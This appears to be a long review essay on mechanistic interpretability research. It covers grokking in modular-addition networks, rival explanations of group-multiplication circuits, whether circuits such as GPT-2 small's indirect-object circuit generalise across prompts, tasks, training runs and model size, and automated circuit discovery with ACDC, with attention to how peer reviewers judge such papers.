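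The 2023 paper's claim to have "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm is still a little too strong. The remaining 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and Nanda has since acknowledged that he and his coauthors didn't understand every detail. They showed that the neurons produce the right products but didn't really explain how such crude components can multiply. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Yip and others later described the multiplication as a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons add up small contributions.

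### Watching the algorithm form

The paper then used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly during training while the network's visible performance stays flat. Restricted loss is the error at each stage of training when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when those frequencies are removed and everything else is kept.

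Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised. Excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, because memorised answers don't depend on any particular frequency. From then until epoch 9,400, training and test loss were flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The rise in excluded loss means that the network relied more and more on the five frequencies, even for sums it had already memorised. An observer without these new measures would have concluded that nothing was happening. In the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and test loss suddenly dropped.

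The general algorithm therefore formed well before grokking became visible, but remnants of the memorised solution spoiled the answers to unseen sums until the cleanup. This gradual build-up counts against the random-walk explanation. It also suggests that weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights during training, was a cause, because the rotation algorithm needs less total weight than a memorised table. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

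Nobody could have computed the measures during training, because they depend on knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that progress measures are typically computed in retrospect like this, and that researchers have demonstrated them most completely on grokking. Nanda and colleagues conceded in their conclusion that they could not predict when the jump would come, that the analysis had taken a lot of manual work, and that the measures apply to one task.

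Other researchers did derive predictions from the general picture. According to the same review, Varma and others (2023) treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. This theory led them to predict, and then observe, "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising if training continues on too little data.

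### Why reviewers might have liked it

A copy of the OpenReview page for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* lists 11 replies but doesn't include their text. The paper's award label is documented, but explanations for it, including the ones that follow, are inferred from the paper and from what Nanda has written about it.

Nanda thinks the paper's main effect was to prove that researchers can recover a nontrivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He credits much of its success to the choice of problem, which he calls partly accidental. People cared about grokking for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and they learned something new about it from the analysis. A small model trained on a clean mathematical task was also unusually easy to analyze.

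That explanation is plausible and can be taken further. The usual complaint about a toy model is that it may not resemble the larger system it represents. That complaint doesn't apply to a study of grokking in this transformer, because researchers discovered grokking in small networks trained on artificial arithmetic. Reviewers who wanted to know whether language models grok could still object, but the main result didn't depend on the answer. Google PAIR, a research group that publishes illustrated explanations of machine learning, later called modular addition "essentially the fruit fly of grokking", while admitting that it isn't clear how to apply the same techniques to the largest models.

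"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" connects its arithmetic task to larger models. Its introduction starts with abilities that appear abruptly as language models grow, and presents grokking as a case study in predicting such changes. That framing gives reviewers from other parts of machine learning a reason to read on. It may have been decisive, but no reviewer is on record as saying so.

 

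This was Nanda's first serious experience of peer review, and he remained unsure whether it had been worth the trouble. The paper was partly meant to draw people into the field, and he guesses that less than half of that benefit came from conference publication. Wide attention on Twitter did much more than publication to make people aware of the work. But he thinks publication made the work look more legitimate and easier to cite, and that the review process made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer.

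He attributes most of that improvement to Lawrence Chan, who also helped the IOI authors with their rebuttals and did nearly all the work of fitting this paper to academic conventions. The paper's statement of contributions credits Chan with much of the framing and technical writing, and with appendices that test how far the results hold for other random seeds, architectures, prime numbers and kinds of regularisation. A sceptical reviewer of a one-network study would want those checks, but the authors don't mention whether a reviewer asked for them.

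Nanda regrets one change, which moved some of the speculation he found most interesting to an appendix. In an earlier informal write-up, he had suggested that large models learn through many small sudden changes that together look like a smooth curve, and had warned that this might be totally wrong. If that is the kind of material that moved, the main text lost its boldest idea but kept the claims that the experiments supported, which seems reasonable for readers who want to know what to believe.

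### Two explanations of one small network

The clean result on modular addition raised the more general question of whether different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same algorithm. Universality is the hypothesis that they do. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which ICML accepted, tested it on a family of tasks from group theory. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Clock addition is one example. The paper's main example was the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, and must output the single reordering $ab$ that has the same effect as the two together.

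Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network generalises the rotation trick. Mathematicians can represent each reordering by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two reorderings. On this account, the network looks up matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\bigr),$$

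where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

The evidence looked as strong as it had for addition. Scores calculated from just two such representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The authors could recover the product matrices from the neurons almost perfectly. Ablating the main product term raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, whereas ablating the parts their algorithm treats as noise did no harm.

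In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up for five and six objects and disagreed with the first paper. ICML accepted their paper too, a year after the first. They found that neurons respond to classes of reorderings called cosets. For five objects, one such class contains all 24 reorderings that put object 1 in fifth place. Each of the two inputs contributes a number to a neuron, and the numbers cancel when the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's class. By combining many neurons, the network in effect determines which object is in which place without matrix multiplication.

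The researchers trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. They predicted that reversing the sign of one input's contribution would stop the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. They also predicted that reversing both signs would have no effect, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Their oddest prediction was that if a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from everything else, a function that also responds to negative numbers should work better than a ReLU. When they swapped one in without retraining, the loss fell.

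Both papers could have so much evidence partly because the two algorithms give nearly the same scores. For the main representation this network uses, the trace equals the number of places in which the candidate agrees with the right answer, minus one. If the right answer is the order 3 1 4 5 2, the candidate 3 1 4 2 5 agrees with it in three places, so its trace is 2. The right answer agrees with itself in all five, so its trace is 4. The outputs alone therefore can't distinguish a network that counts matching places from one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link between the trace and the number of matching places.

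The findings about the neurons were harder to reconcile. Stander and colleagues found no sign of the matrices or their multiplication, except in the simple part of the network that tracks whether a reordering is odd or even. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the matrices from the neurons, but only after suitably recombining the neurons' activations. Recovering a quantity this way shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it in that form. This is probably why the two groups disagreed about what was in the same kind of network.

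### What both papers had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier papers had missed. For four objects, it can be pictured as a tetrahedron, which each reordering turns or reflects so that its corners change places. For five objects, the equivalent shape has five corners and needs four dimensions. The weights do contain the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues, but the network uses them to shuffle a small fixed set of points.

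Each neuron belongs to a pair of these points, $b$ and $b'$. With inputs $x$ and $y$, the score of a candidate $z$ is

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} \bigl(b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\bigr)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl[\,b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a - a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\,\bigr],$$

where $a$ is now a fixed direction in space. The two terms inside the square brackets are equal if the combined reordering carries $b'$ to $b$, and then the neuron is silent. When a neuron fires, it penalises the candidates that carry $b'$ to $b$. The right answer escapes all of these penalties, and every wrong answer incurs at least one.

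Both earlier observations follow from this account. The neurons are built from entries of the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and they are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. Each group had described a real property of individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. The account also explains why networks in the first paper learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other.

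Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the account. Rather than rely on more ablations, they turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, calculates the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others, and checks whether the real network differs from it by less than that margin. If the explanation is good, this should be faster than trying every input.

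Across 100 newly trained networks, trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the new program took 0.75 seconds. The new program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a guarantee and found that many deviated from the proposed structure. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. This is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it may seem, because Wu and colleagues had to translate somebody else's informal explanation into a strict program, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

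These are the two contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues cite in their argument against peer review. They attribute the contradiction to differences in experimental method, but that explanation doesn't quite fit, since Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the architecture and task. The problem was more in inferring a claim about the whole algorithm from a true observation about neurons.

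Nobody involved lacked access to anything. They could inspect every weight, run all 14,400 pairs of inputs and draw on a well-developed branch of mathematics. Even so, two explanations fitted many of the same measurements. Could reviewers have caught the problem? They could hardly have been expected to invent the coset account themselves. But a reviewer of the first paper might have asked how a single layer of ReLUs multiplies two matrices, because the authors demonstrated this step in detail only for the simplest representation, and that is where their explanation later gave way. (Stander and colleagues thank Nanda, an author of the paper they were criticising, for telling them not to hold back.)

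### What the accepted papers have in common

Wu and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2025, even though its main text covers a single group and half the networks remained unexplained. They thank the anonymous reviewers for suggestions that improved its clarity, and Nanda likewise says that review made the grokking paper clearer. These remarks don't explain why reviewers recommended acceptance. We can only infer the reasons by comparing the papers, and comparing only accepted papers can't show that rejected ones lacked the same strengths.

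With that caution, the most likely reason is that each paper asked something a tiny network could answer. Grokking happens in tiny networks. The strong form of universality, on which all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features, makes a claim about every network, so small ones can refute it. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting points and found that they learned different representations. This result survives the later dispute, because it depends on which representations appear in the weights and not on what the network does with them. A small network could not have established universality nearly so easily. (Whether circuits carry over from small language models to large ones is a further question.)

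It also helps that toy models take little compute to train. There is only one GPT-2 small, but researchers can train a hundred small networks to compose permutations and count how many fit the explanation. This count directly addresses reviewers' worry that a result is a fluke. Wu and colleagues ran this kind of check and openly reported a modest result.

Conferences still accept such work. ICML's 2026 programme includes *Sequential Group Composition*, a study of networks that combine a sequence of group elements. The paper defends its tasks as "simple but illustrative" because a network has to learn the underlying rules to solve them. Like the grokking paper by Nanda and colleagues, it uses a small network to study how learning proceeds. If the grokking paper had only explained how a trained transformer adds modulo 113, it would have had the same algorithm and ablations, but reviewers would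 have had much less reason to care. Nanda thinks people take too much interest in the algorithm.

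## Does a circuit found in one small model say anything about other models?

Researchers can study grokking in tiny networks because grokking happens there. A circuit in GPT-2 small needs a different justification. Few people care how a 12-layer model from 2019 completes one type of sentence, so the circuit has to be informative about something else. A reviewer can doubt that it is for four reasons. The model might not use the same heads for a reworded sentence, or for any other task. The heads might not have formed if OpenAI had trained the model again from different random starting weights. And a model hundreds of times larger might solve the task differently. A circuit can generalise in one of these ways and not in another, so saying only that a result "may not generalise" gives authors little guidance on what to test.

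It is hard to say how often reviewers raise each doubt. Chan's account of the IOI reviews contains no complaint about scope, although jy1a's objection to averages comes close to the question about wording, because a circuit that is right only on average may fail on particular sentences. Most of the evidence comes from authors who set out to answer critics. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, call it "a common criticism" that each circuit is specific to one task and so can't contribute to a higher-level understanding of the model. ICLR accepted their reply in 2024 as a spotlight, a distinction above ordinary acceptance. He, Zheng and colleagues, in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, count poor generalisation across tasks among the key limitations of circuit research. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023),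 in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, name the use of small models as a weakness of earlier work, including the IOI paper. Authors have some reason to play up a criticism they are about to answer. Their remarks are good evidence that people make the objections about tasks and size, but not that reviewers often put them in reviews.

### The same task in other words

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when a prompt includes an extra sentence that repeats the right name. They tested only the whole model on those prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) also tested the circuit.

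They generated 200 prompts of each of three kinds. The first was the ordinary IOI sentence, and the second added a remark such as "Anna was happy", so that both names occur twice. The third added another remark about Anna, so that Anna, the right answer, occurs three times and Tom twice. The three-step algorithm gives no answer for the second kind. If the model suppresses whichever name occurs most often, it should prefer Tom on the third.

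| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model could still do the task on both new kinds of prompt, though less well. Nainani and colleagues put its preference for the right name on the second kind at about 89%. That figure appears to be the average logit difference of 2.12 converted into a probability, not the share of answers that were right, so it may not conflict with the higher error rate that Wang and colleagues measured. Oddly, the third column shows that the circuit hardly got worse, and that on the hardest prompts it scored 2.6 times as high as the model it was supposed to explain.

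The faithfulness test caused this, because it ablates everything outside the circuit, and the IOI circuit includes the Duplicate Token Heads only at the second mention of the wrong name. In an ordinary sentence no other name is repeated, so this loses nothing. In the new sentences the full model also detects the repeated "Anna", but the ablation removes that information. The only repetition that can reach the rest of the circuit is Tom's, and Tom is always the wrong answer, so the ablation in effect marks which name to avoid. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

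Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model actually uses on the new prompts. Both circuits contained exactly the same 26 heads as the original. The original circuit has 110 connections. The circuit for the second kind of prompt needed ten more, which let the existing heads process the repeated "Anna", and the circuit for the third kind needed twenty more. The two circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The search started from the original circuit, which favours reuse, but they also measured the effect of every other head in the model and found none worth adding.

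So the three-step explanation did not carry over to the new wordings, even though the heads did. The model seems to rely partly on word order to choose between two repeated names, which the rule "strike out the repeated name" would not predict. The model's logit difference was about 2.8 when the right name came first in the sentence and 1.2 when it came second, and one of the Previous Token Heads attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

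Reworded prompts are therefore a useful thing for a reviewer to ask for, and testing them takes little data or compute. This study needed 600 short sentences and a model that fits on a laptop, and it exposed a flaw in the test that no number of ordinary IOI sentences would have revealed. It would probably also count as a limited extra experiment under ICLR's rebuttal rules. But the new wordings were still very close to the old ones, since they were also English sentences built from templates, with two names and a gift.

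### Can a circuit be too general?

In response to the criticism that circuits are task-specific, Merullo and colleagues present evidence that findings about the IOI circuit, both about particular heads and about the general algorithm, carry over to other tasks. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez compared tasks that are more obviously related, such as continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. They found a shared sub-circuit that detects members of a sequence and predicts the next one in both GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters.

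Such overlap is useful evidence only up to a point, because if a head belonged to the circuit for every task, we would learn nothing about IOI from finding it in the IOI circuit. Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) tested for this problem in five models of two to four billion parameters, on six tasks including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block with a fast approximation of activation patching and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

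These circuits were consistent, since in the median case 89% of an example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task. They were also important, since for most tasks ablating them did more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size. But they were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second search method, the gap was 5.4 points.

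The circuits' size and makeup partly explain this. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, for a total of 234 components. A circuit made of the top 10% has 23 components. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the circuits, so a circuit of that size has to contain most of the 26 MLP blocks, and the circuits for two unrelated tasks will almost inevitably overlap. The hand-built IOI circuit avoids this problem because it consists only of attention heads. But Li and Subramani found that the few heads shared by different tasks' circuits in Llama-3.2-3B also had general-purpose roles.

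They then repeated the analysis with individual neurons instead of whole blocks and got the opposite pattern. The circuits were specific to each task, since ablating a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than ablating another task's neurons. But they were inconsistent within a task, with only about 4% of an example's circuit recurring in at least half of the examples.

The choice of search method matters at least as much. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for two different tasks found by the same method scored 0.56 on average, while circuits for the same task found by two different methods scored 0.23. Differences between published circuits for two tasks may therefore reflect the methods more than the model.

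Reviewers who object that a circuit covers only one task are asking authors to find it in other tasks too. Authors can easily do that with components that are active in every task. It would be better for reviewers to ask for a control in which authors ablate the circuit and check whether performance on an unrelated task drops just as much. Any author who has a second task can do this.

### The same model trained again

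In *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory* (2023), a workshop version of their study of toy networks, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the possible circuits all belong to one family, but that which ones a given network develops, and in what order, is arbitrary.

Language models are harder to check, because developers rarely train the same one twice and release both copies. One exception is Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers saved snapshots during training and trained the smaller sizes from several random starts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used nine random starts for each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott looked for the simplest kind of head, which attends to the word just before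 the current one, by measuring how strongly each head did this at 16 points in training.

All 36 models developed such heads at nearly the same time, after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. This consistent timing contrasts with the toy networks, where even the order of development was arbitrary. The heads' location varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random start, and across model sizes the locations had little in common beyond a tendency towards the middle layers.

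The near-perfect correlations that Trott reports (0.99 on average between models of the same size trained from different random starts) are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same moment will correlate highly. Looking at the preceding word is also so useful for predicting text that it would be surprising if a model didn't learn to do it. Trott, who ran the whole study on a laptop, acknowledges that the measurements cover only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, and treats this case as the minimum that should generalise if anything does.

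In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit survives as training continues. They searched for circuits for four easy tasks, including IOI, in Pythia models at many points during training. Individual heads gained and lost functions. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a Name Mover after about four billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences lost that function late in training, just as a head six layers further up took it on. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

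Tigges and colleagues broke the IOI circuit into its steps to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each step, they measured how much of the effect came from heads of the expected type. For example, they disrupted the S-Inhibition Heads' influence on the Name Movers, then did the same for all earlier heads, and compared the damage. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% in the step where heads write the answer. These shares stayed stable after the circuit first formed.

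That is decent evidence that the algorithm persists when the heads carrying it out change, though not quite as strong as the paper's title suggests. The researchers tested for types of head already known from GPT-2 small, so their method could confirm the old account but was poorly suited to finding a different one. They also used only 70 IOI sentences, and a share of 50% means that something else accounts for half of the effect. The practical lesson for case studies is to be careful with statements about particular heads. "Head 6 in layer 4 copies names" may be true of one snapshot and false of the next, while "some heads copy names, and other heads signal which name to avoid" is more likely to remain true.

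### What "the same circuit" means

If different heads do the same job at different times, it isn't clear whether they form one circuit or two. Trott argues that the field has no agreed answer, and that without one researchers can't say what a finding in one model implies about another. The paper proposes five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. The table lists each with the evidence from the Pythia models.

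| Correspondence | Two mechanisms match if they ... | Evidence from Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | do the same job, wherever they are | heads that copy names in every model tested from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Positional | sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | weak, even between random starts of one model |
| Developmental | appear at the same point in training | strong for previous-word heads, and fairly strong for name-copying heads (two to eight billion tokens) |
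| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | S-Inhibition Heads steer the name-copying heads at every size tested |
| Configurational | occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations | not tested in either study |

Trott considers only the functional correspondence strictly necessary, and compares this to evolution, where different organisms often solve the same problem in different ways. The other four correspondences are still informative. For example, if two circuits do the same job but one appears much later in training, that difference is worth explaining.

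A more radical answer to the demand for generality is to reject it. Psychologists distinguish nomothetic research, which looks for general laws, from idiographic research, which describes individual cases. If interpretability is idiographic, Trott concedes, generality "is indeed not a concern". The reply is that researchers in this field mostly do want general findings, and also need them for practical reasons. Trott quotes a 2020 essay by Olah and others, who wrote that if circuits did not recur across models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

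Reviewers give more credit for admitting that a circuit may not generalise than for arguing that it does. Whether a paper needs to generalise depends on what it claims, which reviewers can see in the abstract. Wang and colleagues ended their abstract by saying that it is feasible to understand large models, which invites the objection that a circuit found in one small model may not generalise. A paper that claimed only to explain GPT-2 small would avoid this objection, but it would have to say why anyone should want that explanation. Purely descriptive work is easiest to justify for a model that millions of people rely on, and most case studies don't examine such models.

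Trott also considers whether automated tools will make the question obsolete, since researchers could find the circuit afresh in each new model. Trott answers that people would still need a vocabulary for describing how the resulting circuits resemble each other. Li and Subramani's results suggest that as long as two automated methods disagree this much about the same task in the same model, running them on every new model would produce many circuits and leave researchers unsure which to believe.

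The models available for study are not a representative sample, because companies and research groups trained them for their own purposes. Testing two more models from the same family adds little, since they share an architecture and usually much of their training data. Reviewers who ask for "more models" would help authors by saying which difference between models worries them.

### Up to 70 billion parameters

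Tigges and colleagues also found that the IOI algorithm looked much the same in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The larger models used Duplicate Token Heads, but the 160-million-parameter model did not. In Pythia, the heads that correspond to GPT-2's Negative Name Movers helped with the task by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right one. Circuits in larger models also tended to have more components. The researchers left out the two largest Pythia models because of the cost, and they warn that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, may not follow the same pattern. All the models were trained on the same text, so some of the agreement may come from the data.

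Lieberum and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and had access to a much larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it picks the letter of the right answer on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to professional accounting. Smaller models of the same family couldn't do this. When the models had to answer with a letter from A to D, the 70-billion version was right 68% of the time and the 7-billion version 26%, which is about chance. The smaller model got 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter.

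The standard techniques worked. The researchers calculated how much each component directly raises the right letter's score above the average of all four letters. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they patched those 45 with activations from a question with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. Some of the 45, the "Correct Letter" heads, attend to the right letter and copy it, much as the Name Movers copy a name.

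This covers only the end of the circuit. Lieberum and colleagues give a preliminary account of the heads that feed into it, but don't explain how the model determines the correct answer. They also say they left out what makes Chinchilla answer with a letter at all. jy1a had criticised the IOI paper for blurring the same distinction between choosing among candidates and producing one.

The researchers found it harder to establish what the Correct Letter heads represent than to locate them. They guessed that the heads use something like "the Nth item in a list". They compressed the signals that determine where the heads attend into three dimensions without losing performance on normal questions. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introduction made no difference. When they replaced A to D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed signals recovered only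 a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to play no part. The heads therefore seem to combine a general sense of position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers expect such details to matter on unusual inputs, such as a question with the options 1, 2, C and D.

Nanda, one of the co-authors, concluded that researchers may as well study small models, where experiments are quick, because nothing fundamental broke at scale and the meaning of the heads is, Nanda guesses, "pretty messy at all scales". The Chinchilla project was "a many month manual slog". There is good support for the claim that nothing fundamental broke. This study couldn't test the guess about messiness, because the smaller Chinchilla models don't have the ability in question, but the unexplained parts of the IOI circuit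 do suggest that small models are messy too.

Chan uses invented numbers to illustrate a subtler reason to doubt that success on small models carries over to larger ones. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10, the full model has a loss of 2.1, and the part researchers can explain has a loss of 2.6. They can report recovering 94% of the performance. But a model a hundredth of the size might also achieve a loss of 2.6, so the explanation could cover everything the smaller model can do and miss exactly what the larger one has gained.

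Circuit analysis has worked on large models since the Chinchilla study, so the objection that it only works on tiny ones is out of date. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, includes an automated search on Code Llama 13B, which is about a hundred times the size of the models usually searched this way. By 2026, Li and Subramani could treat models of two to four billion parameters as routine. Their tasks included multiple-choice questions, and all five models did better than chance on them, so an ability that once required the largest Chinchilla now appears in models small enough to study easily. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected that the smaller Chinchillas failed because such questions were rare in their training data, not because the task was hard. A reviewer who wants to see a behaviour that only capable models have can ask for a newer model, not necessarily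 a very large one.

The objection still applies to explanations. Researchers can locate the important components in a large model, but in Chinchilla there is only weak evidence that they can say what those components mean, and Li and Subramani's results give reason to doubt even the locations. Li and Subramani also tested circuits made of learned features, a kind of component that became popular in 2024 and 2025, and found preliminary evidence that these circuits are not both consistent and specific either.

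### Looking under the streetlight

The Redwood researchers called their own work on IOI "streetlight interpretability". They had preferred tasks with discrete steps because they expected these to produce discrete components. Chan suspects that the early emphasis on such tasks did lasting harm by drawing attention away from memorised phrases and loose rules of thumb, which may account for much of what language models do.

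The same selection affects the studies that test for generality. Tigges and colleagues picked four tasks that were simple enough for small models and that other people had already studied. Lieberum and colleagues used only six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. Trott chose the simplest heads available. Their encouraging results on training and scale therefore come from easy cases. Li and Subramani included some less convenient tasks, and their method failed on Boolean logic. The same components turned up in example after example, but removing them did little more harm than removing random ones.

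Defenders of case studies can reply that an existence proof needs only one example. Before 2022, one could reasonably doubt that any natural behaviour of a real language model could be explained by a few dozen parts, and one circuit was enough to answer that doubt. Nanda has defended the IOI paper in this way, pointing to surprises such as the backup heads, which compensate when another component is removed. Once researchers have seen this in one model, they know to watch for it in others. The argument works for claims that something can happen, even if the task studied was an easy one.

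Case studies have also been a useful source of hypotheses. Tigges and colleagues could look for name-copying heads in Pythia because earlier researchers had described them in GPT-2 small. Nainani and colleagues knew what each head was supposed to do, so they could notice that a standard test gave the answer away. Researchers also need known cases on which to try new tools. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried out a circuit-tracing method from 2025 using GPT-2 small and the task of completing "from 1732 to 17" with a later year, because researchers already understood that circuit well.

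Neither defence supports a claim about how often circuit analysis succeeds. Estimating that would require a sample of tasks chosen without regard to how easy they look. Successes on tasks that people picked because they expected to succeed can't replace such a sample, however many there are. So the streetlight criticism has little force against a paper that claims only to describe one circuit, but a good deal of force against a closing claim about understanding large models in general. Authors could help by listing the behaviours they tried and gave up on, which would take a paragraph in the appendix and no new experiments.

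## What baseline should a circuit analysis be compared with?

A reviewer who accepts that a paper explains one circuit in one model can still ask what the explanation is better than. The IOI paper offered an account of how GPT-2 small chooses a name, and there was no earlier account to compare it with. It also had no new algorithm to test against older ones.

Asking for a baseline is reasonable, but the request can mean several things. The reviewer may want a comparison with a rival search method, which might have found a smaller or more faithful circuit. Or the reviewer may worry that the procedure gives a neat result whatever it is applied to. That worry calls for a random control, such as a randomly chosen circuit of the same size or the same analysis of an untrained network. Another reviewer may doubt that anyone needs the circuit if a simpler technique does the same practical job. Wang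 and colleagues more or less conceded that a simpler technique could have found the error-prone sentences their explanation predicted. If a reviewer writes only "no baselines", the authors have to guess which comparison to run before the rebuttal is due.

### From hand analysis to an algorithm

In 2022, researchers found circuits largely by deciding by hand what to patch next, which is hard to run as a baseline. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) set out the procedure as a workflow and automated one step, the search for the edges that matter. Its main algorithm is called ACDC.

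ACDC treats the model as a graph in which each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one reads the output of the earlier one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs but about 32,000 edges, because a component can read from everything before it and each head has three separate inputs.

1. Keep all the edges to begin with, and give every prompt a corrupted partner, as in activation patching.
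2. Start at the output and take the edges leading into it one at a time.
3. Overwrite what an edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Compare the resulting next-word probabilities with those of the intact model.
4. If the probabilities have hardly moved further from the intact model's, drop the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Step back to the next node and repeat until no nodes are left.

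The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph, ACDC drops the edge $e$ when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.01 and the distance so far is 0.100. If removing an edge raises the distance to 0.104, the edge is left out of the circuit because the increase is less than $\tau$. If removing it raises the distance to 0.130, the edge stays. The researcher still chooses $\tau$, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit, so the result still depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

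As baselines, Conmy and colleagues adapted two methods from pruning, which is normally used to make networks smaller and faster. Subnetwork probing learns which parts to switch off by balancing performance against the number of parts it keeps. HISP ranks attention heads by an importance score calculated from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared the circuits found by its algorithm, ACDC, with circuits that people had found by hand. The best-known result is for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task (continuing "from 1732 to 17"). ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found, and they covered all five of its component types. This figure doesn't show how many of the earlier circuit's edges ACDC missed.

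A circuit found by humans is an imperfect reference for scoring an algorithm. The algorithm is penalized for finding a real edge that the humans overlooked and for leaving out an edge that they included needlessly. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The IOI circuit failed a completeness test run by the researchers who found it, so an algorithm that matched it perfectly would have reproduced its gaps. The number of edges in the reference also depends on how researchers draw the graph. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit, and Nainani and colleagues counted 110.

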